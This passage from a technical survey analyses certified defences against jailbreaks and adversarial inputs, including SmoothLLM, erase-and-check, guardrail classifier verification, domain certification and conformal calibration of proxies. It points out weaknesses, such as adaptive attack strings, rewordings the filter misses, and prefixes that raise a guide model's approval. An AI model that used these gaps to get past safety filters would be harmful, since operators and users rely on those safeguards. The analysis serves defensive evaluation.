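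The suffix figures also depend on a detector that counts a prompt as harmful even when a tiny share of its copies are flagged. With masking at β = 25%, the guaranteed share of flagged copies after a seven-token suffix is at most 0.25⁷, or one in 16,384. The average budget for masking was 6.57 tokens, so some prompts must have reached seven, and the detector's threshold must be that low. An operator would need to run about 49,000 copies of the prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing one flagged. Such a threshold is conceivable only because Chen and colleagues worded the detector's instructions so cautiously that it flagged no normal requests in their tests.

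A related method has an error in its certificate. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, show the model random selections of the user's tokens, hide the rest and take a majority vote on whether to refuse. They assume that the attacker can't alter the surrounding template, such as the operator's instructions. Let c be the probability that a selection contains no altered token. For a vote between two outcomes, their algorithm certifies the decision if the winner's share exceeds 1 − c. That ensures only that the winner keeps some votes under attack, whereas keeping a majority requires a share above 1.5 − c.

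For example, suppose a model sees five tokens of a ten-token prompt at a time and refuses for every selection. The published condition certifies the refusal against five altered tokens, although only one of the 252 possible selections avoids them all. If the model complies whenever it sees an altered token, the attacker would win the vote by 251 to 1.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence by Alexander Robey and colleagues, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the language model on each copy and returns a response that agrees with the majority. Changing a few characters often disables the strings that automated attacks produce. The original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its string have changed.

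Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters. The success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still succeeds with at most a small probability after k or more changes, and estimated this probability from measured attacks.

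In their worked case, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240. On Llama 2, the attack's measured success rate is below 5% once six characters of the string are changed. The chance that at least six of the 24 changes hit the string is 97.8%, so a single copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. By their formula, a vote among three copies raises this lower bound to 98.6%. They suggest ten copies for a target of 95%.

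The vote helps this much only if the 5% rate holds for each attack string, but the measured rate is an average over many strings. The average would also be 5% if one string in 20 survived all changes and the others survived none, and the defence would then fail against that one string however many copies the vote used.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who searches for strings that survive random changes could raise the success rate above the measured one. Their result is a forecast for known kinds of attack. It doesn't give an error bound for every attack within a budget, or a guaranteed budget.

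### Does paraphrase defeat the purpose?

A paraphrase can keep a request's meaning while changing nearly every token, so it exceeds any small edit budget. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out that the guarantees of erase-and-check and SmoothLLM don't apply when the harm lies in the meaning of the whole prompt.

The objection is nearly decisive for token substitutions. An attacker needs far more than two edits to reword a sentence, and the bomb and cake example rules out much larger budgets.

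Erase-and-check handles rewording better. A rewording with nothing added is another harmful prompt, and if the filter flags it, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag it with up to d tokens added. Adding gibberish within that budget therefore doesn't help the attacker, who has to find a wording that the filter misses with nothing added. Such a miss is an ordinary classification error, which developers can measure and reduce, but it is easy to exploit while the filter misses 8% of requests. If the filter missed each rewording independently at that rate, an attacker who tried ten would have a 57% chance of getting at least one through.

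Malware authors can similarly move code around or append harmless data without changing what the program does, and adding bytes takes very little effort. The byte budget therefore covers small edits to an existing file but does little to restrict an author willing to rebuild it.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to account for meaning in the certificate by using synonyms as the noise and discarding noisy copies whose meaning has drifted. With ChatGPT-3.5, it reports average radii of 1.58 words for judging sentiment, 3.51 for sorting news articles and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. These guarantees are doubtful because the proof builds on a bound for hidden words, while a synonym still reveals a lot about the word it replaces. The radius also applies to a shortened text from which a language model has removed the less important words. An attacker edits the full text,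 where changing one word could alter which other words the model keeps.

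## Language-model safeguards: guarantees without an edit budget

Rewording a request exceeds any small edit budget, so some researchers have dropped such budgets. One approach describes harmful prompts by the numbers they produce inside a safety filter. Another limits what the model can reply, whatever the prompt.

### A box around known toxic examples

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, check guardrail classifiers, which are safety filters for prompts or replies. In these, a transformer turns the text into a list of numbers x, called activations. A final linear layer computes z = w·x + b, and the sigmoid function converts z into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ. Because the sigmoid always rises with z, this happens exactly when z exceeds t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

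The method runs known toxic examples through the transformer and draws a box around all their activations. If the box extends from lᵢ to uᵢ in direction i, the lowest z in it is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

This is interval arithmetic for a single linear layer, so it is exact. If z_min is above t, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, it misses at least one. To get a tighter box, Kezins and colleagues first rotate the coordinates to match the directions in which the examples vary most. They rotate w the same way, which leaves every score unchanged.

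The alternative is to fit one or more Gaussian distributions to the same activations. For a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, z is normally distributed with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The probability that the classifier flags a random point from this distribution is

1 − Φ((t − mean of z) / standard deviation of z).

With several Gaussians, the result is a weighted average of these probabilities.

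The two methods can give very different results for the same classifier. Suppose four toxic examples have the activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the classifier flags a text if z = x₁ + 3x₂ + 4 is positive. The values of z are 7, 1, 7 and 1, so it flags all four. But the box has a corner at (−3, −1), where z is −2, so the box fails verification. Under the Gaussian, z has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, so the probability of being flagged is 91%.

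### What the failed boxes show

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the boxes and Gaussians from 10,000 toxic examples in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They tried two thresholds for each classifier. One gave the best balance of misses and false alarms on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test examples, and the other was the lowest score that any toxic test example received. For Llama the two thresholds were the same.

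| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic test examples flagged | Harmless test examples flagged | Probability of a flag under the Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 80% |

For every classifier and threshold, the single box contained points that the classifier would miss. Replacing it with several smaller boxes around clusters of examples didn't help.

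The single boxes were bound to fail because each contains all the examples it was built from, and each classifier missed some of them. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below both thresholds. A single box can pass only if the classifier flags all 10,000 examples, so one wrongly labelled example could make it fail. Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the failures are not just an artefact of loose boxes. The misses are real, but running the classifier on the examples is enough to find them. Whether the boxes would pass without these examples is unknown.

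They might still fail, because a corner of the box may not correspond to any real prompt, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn an activation back into text.

A box can also be too small. When Kezins and colleagues built Llama's box from 9,900 examples, it contained only 23% of the 100 they had held out. Even if that box had passed, its guarantee would not have covered the other 77%. Yet Llama was the most accurate of the three classifiers. The researchers' explanation is that Llama's representations of harm are spread over a very wide region.

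Much of the shortfall may come from the number of directions. In any one direction, a new example has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the first 9,900. Llama's activations have 4,096 directions, and if these were independent, only 44% of new examples would fall within the range in all of them. For the 768 directions of the smallest GPT-2, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured for their GPT-2 classifier.

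The most serious gap is that the proof covers only the last layer. An attacker changes the text, which the transformer then maps to an activation. The proof does not guarantee that a reworded prompt's activation stays inside the box, so even a box that passes would not give an error bound against attacks.

### A rate under a fitted distribution

The Gaussian figures apply to activations drawn at random from the fitted distribution, so they are not rates under attack either. An attacker would look for prompts whose activations fall in the part of the distribution that the classifier misses, or outside the distribution.

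They are also doubtful as estimates for ordinary toxic text. BERT flagged 86% of the toxic test examples at its higher threshold, but the Gaussian figure is 55%. Kezins and colleagues used a single Gaussian for BERT, in effect fitting a bell curve to the 10,000 values of z and taking the share above t. Either the curve fits badly or the test examples differ from the 10,000 used for the fit. Counting how many of the 10,000 the classifier flags would be simpler and require no assumption about the distribution's shape.

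*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this approach to filters that use a language model as the judge. It bounds the share of attacks that the filter misses, using methods such as the Clopper–Pearson limit. The bound holds for new inputs from the same source as the labelled examples, and the paper states that the bound does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter.

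In the first method, the box takes the place of ε. One could compute a guaranteed size by shrinking the box towards its centre until it passes, which in the four-example case happens once each side is less than two-thirds of its original length. But the smaller box contains none of the four examples, and its size can't be converted into a limit on what an attacker may write.

The other method replaces ε with a probability distribution. An operator can choose a target miss rate and solve the formula for the threshold. In the four-example case, a target of 5% means flagging every text with z above −0.93. The operator sets this threshold, and it puts no condition on the attacker. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the Gaussian figure to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59% of harmless examples.

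### Limiting what the model can reply

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a chatbot built for one topic, such as health advice, gives a particular off-topic reply, whatever the prompt. Its algorithm, VALID, combines a capable general model L with a small guide model G trained only on text about the permitted topic.

1. L proposes a reply y to the prompt x.
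2. G computes the probability of y without seeing the prompt.
3. The system returns y if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a setting chosen by the operator.
4. Otherwise, L proposes another reply. After T rejected proposals, the system refuses to answer.

Only replies that pass the test can reach the user, so a single proposal leads to the reply y with a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Adding this up over T proposals gives

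probability of returning y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt of any length and wording.

For example, let k = 2 and T = 1, and suppose L gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1, so the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If the reply is medical and G gives each token 0.05, the limit is about 10⁻⁷ and the reply passes. If the reply is about tax fraud and G gives each token 0.01, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁴ and the system rejects it. A prompt that orders the model to repeat the tax-fraud reply word for word makes L more likely to propose it, so the reply fails by a wider margin. To get the reply accepted, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes L less likely to propose it.

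Emde and colleagues use ε for the limit on the probability, so it is an error bound, not a perturbation budget. The attacker can choose any prompt. As with the Gaussians, a target probability determines a setting of the safeguard, in this case k. An operator can solve the bound for k on each of a collection of off-topic replies and keep the strictest value.

Here, however, the target can also become a condition on the number of attempts an attacker makes. The bound applies to each attempt separately, so the probability that n attempts produce a given reply is at most n times the per-attempt limit. If that limit is 10⁻⁵, the chance of getting the reply stays at or below 1% for up to 1,000 attempts.

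### The price in refusals

In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and G was a 184-million-parameter model trained on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions and answers. The off-topic replies came from a general question-answering dataset. With T = 1, a limit of 10⁻⁵ on each off-topic reply meant rejecting 15% of the correct medical replies. Allowing five proposals instead of one roughly halved false refusals at most settings and made the bound only five times weaker.

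Emde and colleagues also counted a question as correct only if L chose the right answer and the system would accept the full written answer. On PubMedQA, L alone scored 73.4%, while the system scored 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. On medical questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, the system scored only 37.1% at a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. The guide had learned the style of PubMedQA and assigned low probabilities to correct answers written differently.

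### One reply or all replies

The limit applies to each reply separately, but an attacker usually doesn't care about the exact wording. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service with ten requests per second that can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. That limit is right for one specific reply. If any of 1,000 replies would do the same harm, the limit on each has to be 1,000 times lower.

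Summing the bound over all off-topic replies of N tokens gives T · 2^(kN) times the total probability that G assigns to them. With k = 2 and T = 1, this multiplier is about a million for ten tokens and about 10⁶⁰ for 100. A useful limit on off-topic replies as a group would therefore require G to assign them almost no probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total is intractable and instead certify the worst reply in a finite collection.

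A reply outside the collection can have a weaker limit. An attacker might tell L to begin with a string to which G assigns unusually high probability, and then give the forbidden answer. The formula still holds for the combined reply, but the limit it gives could be higher than for any reply in the collection.

The guide also can't distinguish good advice from bad, so a chatbot restricted to medicine in this way could still recommend a fatal dose. The guide captures meaning only to a limited extent and doesn't take the question as input, so it accepts "once a year" as an answer both to how often a tax report is due and to how often one should shower.

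### What the NIST theorem proves

In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) considers the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for all but finitely many prompts. A program can search through all harmful prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which it finds a proof of the statement. Apart from a fixed amount of code, it contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt, that would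 contradict the proof. So for large n the statement has no proof for any harmful prompt, although it is true for infinitely many of them.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement concerns the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. A filter that accepts only 1,000 approved prompts is a finite set of rules, and it blocks every other prompt. It would be nearly useless for a chatbot, but the theorem doesn't require that harmless prompts get through.

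The version for models with a limited prompt length has a further gap. If short programs can output every harmful prompt, the statement is false for every such prompt. The proof then treats the checker's failure to prove a false statement as an example of an unprovable truth.

The practical claim may still be correct, since attackers have repeatedly found ways around deployed filters, but it rules out only universal robustness. Erase-and-check guarantees detection only for prompts made by adding up to d tokens to one that the filter already flags. VALID is a fixed safeguard that accepts every prompt and has a proved limit on the probability of particular replies, which no prompt can exceed.

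Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related limit that does concern the property of interest. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI system and must decide which may run. One such program might search for the solution to a puzzle and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that could certify every safe program and no unsafe one would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Running the programs eventually exposes every violation, but some safe programs can never be certified.

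This limits completeness, but a sound gatekeeper can still certify many safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every rule checkable, though checking some programs takes about as long as running them for the full time. A gatekeeper can also use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, if such a list exists. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, similarly concludes that any fixed sound verifier fails to certify compliant cases above some level of complexity, and takes this as a reason to attach proofs to individual cases.

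The NIST claim has no counterpart to ε, because it lets the attacker use any prompt, and it gives no error rate. It is equally consistent with a filter that one prompt in a trillion evades and a filter that half of all harmful prompts evade. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. That would be a budget in money, which red teams can only estimate because they may have missed a cheaper attack.

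## Certificates in use: future inputs and inputs already attacked

The error bounds in earlier sections mostly describe a fixed set of test inputs. A deployed classifier receives new inputs, some of which an attacker may already have altered. A confidence limit extends a bound to new inputs. Altered inputs are a harder problem because the operator never sees the clean versions.

### Confidence limits for both forms

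If the test inputs are drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, the number that might fail at a budget ε follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson limit used in randomised smoothing also applies. If none of 1,000 test inputs might fail, the upper limit q at 95% confidence solves (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives 0.30%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should report all classification results with such a limit.

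| Test inputs | Failures at ε | Measured bound | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 22.2% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 20.7% |

The first row uses the ten inputs from the worked example at the start, at ε = 0.25. In addition to these limits, each randomised smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false, usually 0.1%.

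With 1,000 test inputs and a target rate of 20%, the guaranteed budget on the test set is the 201st-smallest certified radius. A guarantee for future inputs needs a lower confidence limit on the 20% quantile of certified radii, which is a radius that almost certainly belongs to the weakest fifth of the whole population. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 4% chance of containing fewer than 179 inputs from that fifth, so the 179th-smallest radius is safe at 95% confidence. According to the manual page for *eqnpar* in the statistics package EnvStats, the binomial formula behind this rank remains a safe bound for discrete data, so radii counted in tokens or bytes, where many inputs tie, need no special treatment.

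Stricter targets require larger samples. Even if the operator reports the smallest radius in the sample, a target of 20% needs at least 14 inputs, 5% needs 59 and 1% needs 299. The ten inputs from the worked example are therefore too few to support any budget for a 20% target at this confidence.

The operator has to choose ε or the target before looking at the results. Picking the most attractive point on the curve afterwards requires a limit that covers the whole curve at once. For 1,000 inputs, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such a limit by adding 3.9 percentage points to the error bound at every budget.

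These limits hold however the radii are distributed, but *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals*, a textbook chapter, points out that they still require random sampling from the population of interest. Future clean inputs must therefore come from the same distribution as the test inputs. The attacker is allowed to alter each one within ε but not to choose which clean inputs arrive. This is a strong assumption for malware, because its writers keep producing new programs. If 5% of future files came from a new source and all of those files failed, a limit of 22.2% would rise to 26.1%.

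### Certificates for decisions that are already wrong

The error bound does not require computing certificates after deployment, because a clean input's radius protects it whether or not anyone computes that radius. Some systems, however, certify each input as it arrives and treat a certificate as a reason to trust the decision. Cullen and colleagues object that if an attacker has already moved an input well into the wrong class, the wrong decision can have a certificate too. A certificate is therefore not evidence that the input is clean.

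Suppose a detector flags an input if a number x is positive, and the attacker's budget is 1. A harmful input starts at 0.4, and the attacker moves it to −0.6. The detector passes it, and this decision has a radius of 0.6. If an attacker could move it to −1.5, the "pass" decision would have a radius of 1.5.

The reply is that the second move, with a size of 1.9, exceeds the budget. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, the clean input lies within ε of the received one. A certificate with a radius of at least ε at the received input therefore covers the clean input too, and both inputs must receive the same decision. In the example, a system that requires a radius of 1 would refuse to certify the input at −0.6. Cullen and colleagues accept that the decision stays constant under such a limit, but add that it may still be wrong.

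Requiring a certified radius of at least ε at the received input also increases the size of the attack needed to change the decision. A straight line from a clean input to an altered version with a different decision crosses a decision boundary. If the clean input has a certified radius r, the crossing is at least r from the clean input and at least ε from the altered one, so an attack that meets the requirement and changes the decision must have a size of at least r + ε.

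The drawback is that the system has to reject uncertified inputs, and an attacker can cause rejections. An attack of size ε can reduce a smoothed classifier's certified radius by up to ε, so a clean input needs a radius of 2ε to guarantee that a radius of ε remains after the attack. With a budget of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 would give a correct, certified answer for 46% of images without an attack, but would guarantee one for only 37% if an attacker altered every image.

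A certificate computed at the received prompt has to cover the reverse of the attacker's edits. If the attacker inserted tokens, it has to cover deletions, because deleting those tokens recovers the clean prompt.

A certificate's guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within ε, and nobody enforces that limit. An attacker who exceeds ε, or who rotates an image instead of perturbing its pixels, can still get a certificate for a wrong decision. A certificate also doesn't correct the network's mistakes on clean inputs. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certified 70.1% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.14, but 14.0% of all images were certified with the wrong label, so about one in five certified decisions was wrong without any attack.

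Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers, because they reveal where adversarial examples can't be. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This doesn't weaken a guarantee within ε, which already covers every attacker. But a radius could help a black-box attacker find a successful change just outside the budget. (A white-box attacker can compute the radius anyway.)

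Cullen and colleagues argue that partial protection may not be better than none, because users who see the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences. This is a reason to state the budget and the ordinary error rate next to every certificate, rather than to stop using certificates.

### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

Certifying every input on arrival with randomised smoothing takes a lot of computation, so Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that takes little. They call this test a proxy and allow it to be wrong at a chosen rate, which they set with conformal risk control, a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022).

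The method needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, such as a threshold for approving an input. It also needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases with λ. Given n calibration inputs with losses Lᵢ(λ) and a target α, the operator picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the loss on the next input, which is unknown but at most 1. If we knew that loss, we could choose λ so that the average loss over all n + 1 inputs was at most α. Since the inputs come in random order, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would also be at most α. Assuming a loss of 1 instead can only make our choice of λ more cautious, so it cannot raise the expected loss.

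Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the method is used with a non-monotonic loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such losses and to several settings at once, provided that adding or removing one calibration input changes the risk only slightly.

This guarantee is weaker than a confidence limit. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, conformal risk control allows four failures, while a limit at 95% confidence allows only one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that the expectation covers the random choice of calibration data as well as the new input, so one particular calibration set can give a rate above the target. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model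 on 1,000 images so that it would miss an average of at most 10% of the pixels showing a polyp. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 points, so many single splits exceeded 10%. (Some of that spread comes from testing on only 781 images.)

Conformal risk control can also produce a guaranteed budget, because a smaller budget is more cautious. For a target of 20% and 1,000 certified radii, it sets the budget at the 200th-smallest radius. This falls between the 201st, which applies to the test set alone, and the 179th, which applies at 95% confidence.

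### Carrying the guarantee over to attacked inputs

Calibration on clean inputs does not by itself protect against attacks. The surrogate network in the section on randomised smoothing had the same weakness. Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this by using each calibration input's worst loss within the budget, but computing that loss requires a certificate for the proxy.

Zargarbashi and colleagues use noise instead, an idea from their earlier paper *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025). The procedure has four steps.

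1. Run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred clean images, which need no labels.
2. Add noise to each image once, run the model on the noisy copy and record the score of the predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that smoothing could not certify.
4. For each image received in use, take a majority vote over 50 noisy copies to get the label. Then run the model on one more noisy copy and approve the label if its score is above the threshold.

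A false approval occurs when an attack has changed the label and the proxy approves the new label. If smoothing certifies the clean image, no attack within the budget can change its label, so only uncertified images can lead to false approvals. Counting every approved uncertified image as a false approval overestimates the risk.

Suppose the proxy approves noisy copies of an uncertified clean image with probability q. By the half-space argument for Gaussian noise, an attack of size r can raise this to at most

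Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).

Calibration gives only the average of q over images, but this is enough to bound the effect of an attack because the formula is concave in q. For a given average, an attack does the most harm when q is the same for every image. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, an attack can raise an average of 2.7% to at most 5%, so the operator calibrates for 2.7% to guarantee 5% under attack. With 500 calibration images, the proxy can then approve up to 12 uncertified ones.

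As with any single noisy decision, the attacker may know the model, the clean image and the whole procedure, but not the noise.

This argument has a gap when applied to the published algorithm. The smoothing formula requires the same test on the clean and the attacked image. During calibration, the proxy checks the score of the clean image's label, but in use it checks the score of the received image's label. These labels differ in every false approval. Suppose 51% of an image's noisy copies are classified as "cat" with low confidence and 49% as "dog" with very high confidence. Calibration records no approvals because the score for "cat" is always too low. A slight attack can make "dog" the majority, and the proxy then approves the attacked image about half the time.

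Calibrating on the highest score of any class would close the gap but would probably mean fewer approvals. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, the 5% limit is unproved for their thresholds. In an attack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a false-approval rate of 0.69%, below the limit, but they did not design the attack to exploit this gap.

### What the proxy saves on ImageNet

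Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the proxy on 2,048 ImageNet images with Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 and a target of 5%. The smoothing certificate takes 1,950 runs per image and the proxy takes one. In the fallback version, the system runs the full certificate on every image the proxy rejects.

| L2 radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by the proxy | Approved without a smoothing certificate | Limit used in calibration | Average runs with fallback |
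|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 473 |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 779 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 992 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1,462 |

At a radius of 0.14, the proxy wrongly approves 2.3% of images, meaning that smoothing could not certify them. Some of these may be robust, since smoothing often underestimates the true radius. With the fallback, the system approves 72.4% of images, which is the 70.1% that smoothing certifies plus these 2.3%.

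The average of 779 runs implies that the proxy rejects 39.9% of images, but an approval rate of 56.1% means it rejects 43.9%, which would take about 857 runs. The average and the approval rate may come from different calibration sets.

These counts also exclude the 50 runs needed for the label. With those included, the proxy alone takes 51 runs and the fallback takes 829, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing, so the fallback is only 2.4 times as fast. In the tests described earlier, early stopping made smoothing about five times as fast and kept the stronger guarantee, though from a much larger baseline of 100,000 runs. An operator could use both, since early stopping would also speed up the fallback.

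Using the proxy alone saves far more. At a radius of 0.14, 48.5% of images were approved with the correct label, while 41.2% were certified and correct with LipNeXt at almost the same budget. But LipNeXt needs only one run in total, and each of its certificates holds for the individual image.

The proxy works less well at larger radii because the limit used in calibration shrinks. The left side of the calibration formula can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so with 500 calibration images and a 5% target, the proxy must reject everything at radii above about 0.62. A radius of 0.75 requires about 1,200 calibration images. The proxy failed at 0.75 on CIFAR-10 because the calibration set was too small, although Zargarbashi and colleagues attribute the failure to the severity of the attack.

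More computation during calibration also helps. Another version runs the model on 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, estimates q separately for each image and applies the smoothing formula to each estimate. On a vision transformer at a radius of 0.5, this raised the approval rate from 37.5% to 49.8%, and each new image still needed one certification run.

### Who bears the errors

The proxy's guarantee, like the surrogate's, is marginal: it holds on average over images, so the proxy could still accept a changed label almost every time for a particular image. Full smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee, which holds for each image.

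The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If the proxy approves 20% of inputs and wrongly approves 5%, a quarter of its approvals are wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured approvals by class on clean CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.12.

| Class | Approved | Approved without a smoothing certificate | Share of approvals without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
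| Truck | 62.1% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.8% | 12.0% |

The calibration limit was 2.97%, and four of the ten classes exceeded it. Approvals of cat images are about three times as likely to lack a certificate as approvals of ship images. On ImageNet, the rate was zero in the best 100 classes and 4.3% in the worst 100, but the test set has only about two images per class, so much of that difference could be chance.

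In a system that checks identity documents, documents from one country could be the equivalent of the cats. The overall rate could meet the target even if the holders of those documents were far more exposed to tampering than everyone else.

A separate threshold for each group would help, but each group would need its own calibration set, and the attacker must not be able to change an input's group. Grouping by predicted class doesn't meet this condition, because a successful attack changes the predicted class and therefore the threshold. Grouping by the country that issued a document would work if the operator knows the country from another source.

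An attacker can also concentrate on the weak cases. Suppose that for 1% of clean inputs, an attack always succeeds and the proxy always approves the result. These inputs produce an overall false-approval rate of only 1%, well within a 5% target, but an attacker who submits nothing else succeeds every time. Repeated attempts also add risk, because the system draws fresh noise for each one.

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy when a limited error rate is tolerable, for example to audit large datasets or decide which inputs need the full certificate. When users choose what to submit and one false approval could do serious harm, the operator should run the full certificate on every input.
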